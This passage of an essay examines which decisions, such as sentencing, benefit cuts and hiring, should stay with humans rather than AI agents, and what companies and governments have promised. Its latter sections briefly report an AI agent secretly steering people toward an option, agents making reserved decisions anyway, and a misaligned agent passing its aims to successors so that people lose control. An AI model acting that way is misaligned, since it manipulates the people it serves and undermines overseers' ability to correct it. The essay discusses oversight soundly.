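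Combining criteria gives a better list of non-delegable decisions than any single criterion, since none is satisfactory alone. A decision could go on the list if the loss at stake is grave and hard to reverse, and the decision either calls for discretion or falls to someone who already owes the affected person care. Decisions about prison and life support qualify. A fixed ten-year sentence still qualifies, because the judge has duties to the defendant even when she can't choose the penalty. The airbag, the parking fine and most job rejections do not. The benefit cut qualifies if the claimant has a caseworker, or if the city can choose when to stop the money and might leave her unable to pay her rent. Otherwise it is a borderline case, and a ban may be too blunt.

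### Bans, opt-outs and appeals

Ober and Tasioulas (2024) propose a "qualified" human right to a human decision in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper linked to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The right covers decisions that significantly affect other people's rights, duties or basic interests, such as hiring, prison sentences, loans, welfare benefits, university admissions and priority for medical treatment. It varies in strength: it may bar an AI system from making the decision, let the person opt out beforehand in favour of a human, or let them appeal to a human afterwards.

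They leave it to democratic publics, with expert help, to decide which of their examples call for a ban, an opt-out or an appeal, and they accept that countries may reasonably reach different answers. The combined test suggests a ban on AI decisions about prison and life support. A claimant in a borderline case could be allowed to opt out before her payments stop. An appeal is probably enough for a parking fine, if the right covers such a small matter at all.

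Letting job applicants choose a human reader is awkward because they are competing with each other. If 50 of 200 applicants asked for one, the employer would have to compare a manager's opinion of those 50 with an agent's scores for the rest. It would be fairer to let anyone the agent ranked low ask the manager for a second look, or to have the manager read every application.

Ober and Tasioulas defend the right mostly with reasons that Tasioulas has given elsewhere, such as the value of a decision-maker who can answer for a decision. They add that something would be missing even if an AI judge were conscious and autonomous. A human judge who shows mercy to a man with a terrible childhood may think that she could have ended up in his place. An AI could pass the same sentence, but it would mean something different because the AI does not share the human condition. This argument supports a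 ban on machine sentencing much better than a ban on machines that apply a 50-metre rule. Ober and Tasioulas say that their reasons are not conclusive and do not exclude AI judges from every case.

The right would also have a serious drawback where judges are scarce. Ober and Tasioulas cite backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, which advocates use to argue for AI judges. Someone with a small debt claim could wait years after opting out of an AI judge, and might never get a decision if AI judges were banned. An AI ruling that could be appealed to a human would probably serve that person better.

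All three forms of the right must take account of the agent's chain of steps. If the claimant opts for an officer after the agent has assembled her file, the officer still gets the other patient's report. An appeal that only rechecks whether 200 is more than 50 is useless. Even a ban on machine sentencing would achieve little if an agent had chosen which of the defendant's records the judge saw. People therefore need a right to have a human re-examine the evidence, including whatever the agent decided not to collect.

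### What companies and governments have promised

AI companies face a similar question about their own work. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research describe these companies handing research over to agents. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, but it is unclear which of these the companies would leave to people as agents improve. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people approve certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

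Pistillo and colleagues propose that each company disclose a list of decisions reserved for humans, which might include starting a large training run, releasing a model for use inside the company, and shutting agents down. They call these decisions "non-delegable", but "reserved" is more accurate. Companies would also report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway, and how often their staff rejected proposals with deliberate flaws. Human review is worth testing because when an AI agent secretly promoted an option in one trial, people chose it 86% of the time. Companies have a reason to keep the list short, because waiting for humans slows agents down. Anthropic says that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a human.

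The reason for this list is safety. If an agent with bad aims approved the training and testing of its successors, it could pass those aims on, and people might lose control of the process. A company that could prove its agents were trustworthy would no longer have that reason to keep the decisions for humans.

Developers' published rules for their models also mostly concern control. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is close to Susienka's worry about people who delegate too much, and care has something in common with the respect she thinks claimants deserve. But a faithful model will presumably apply the medical test if the city lawfully instructs it to.

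In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that puts human control of its models ahead of finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. An agent that followed the code could still stop the claimant's payments, because the city's rules allow this.

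Governments have promised less. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham was mainly concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is again a concern about safety. A city could meet a demand for human control by keeping an official ready to switch the agent off, even if nobody ever opened a claimant's file.
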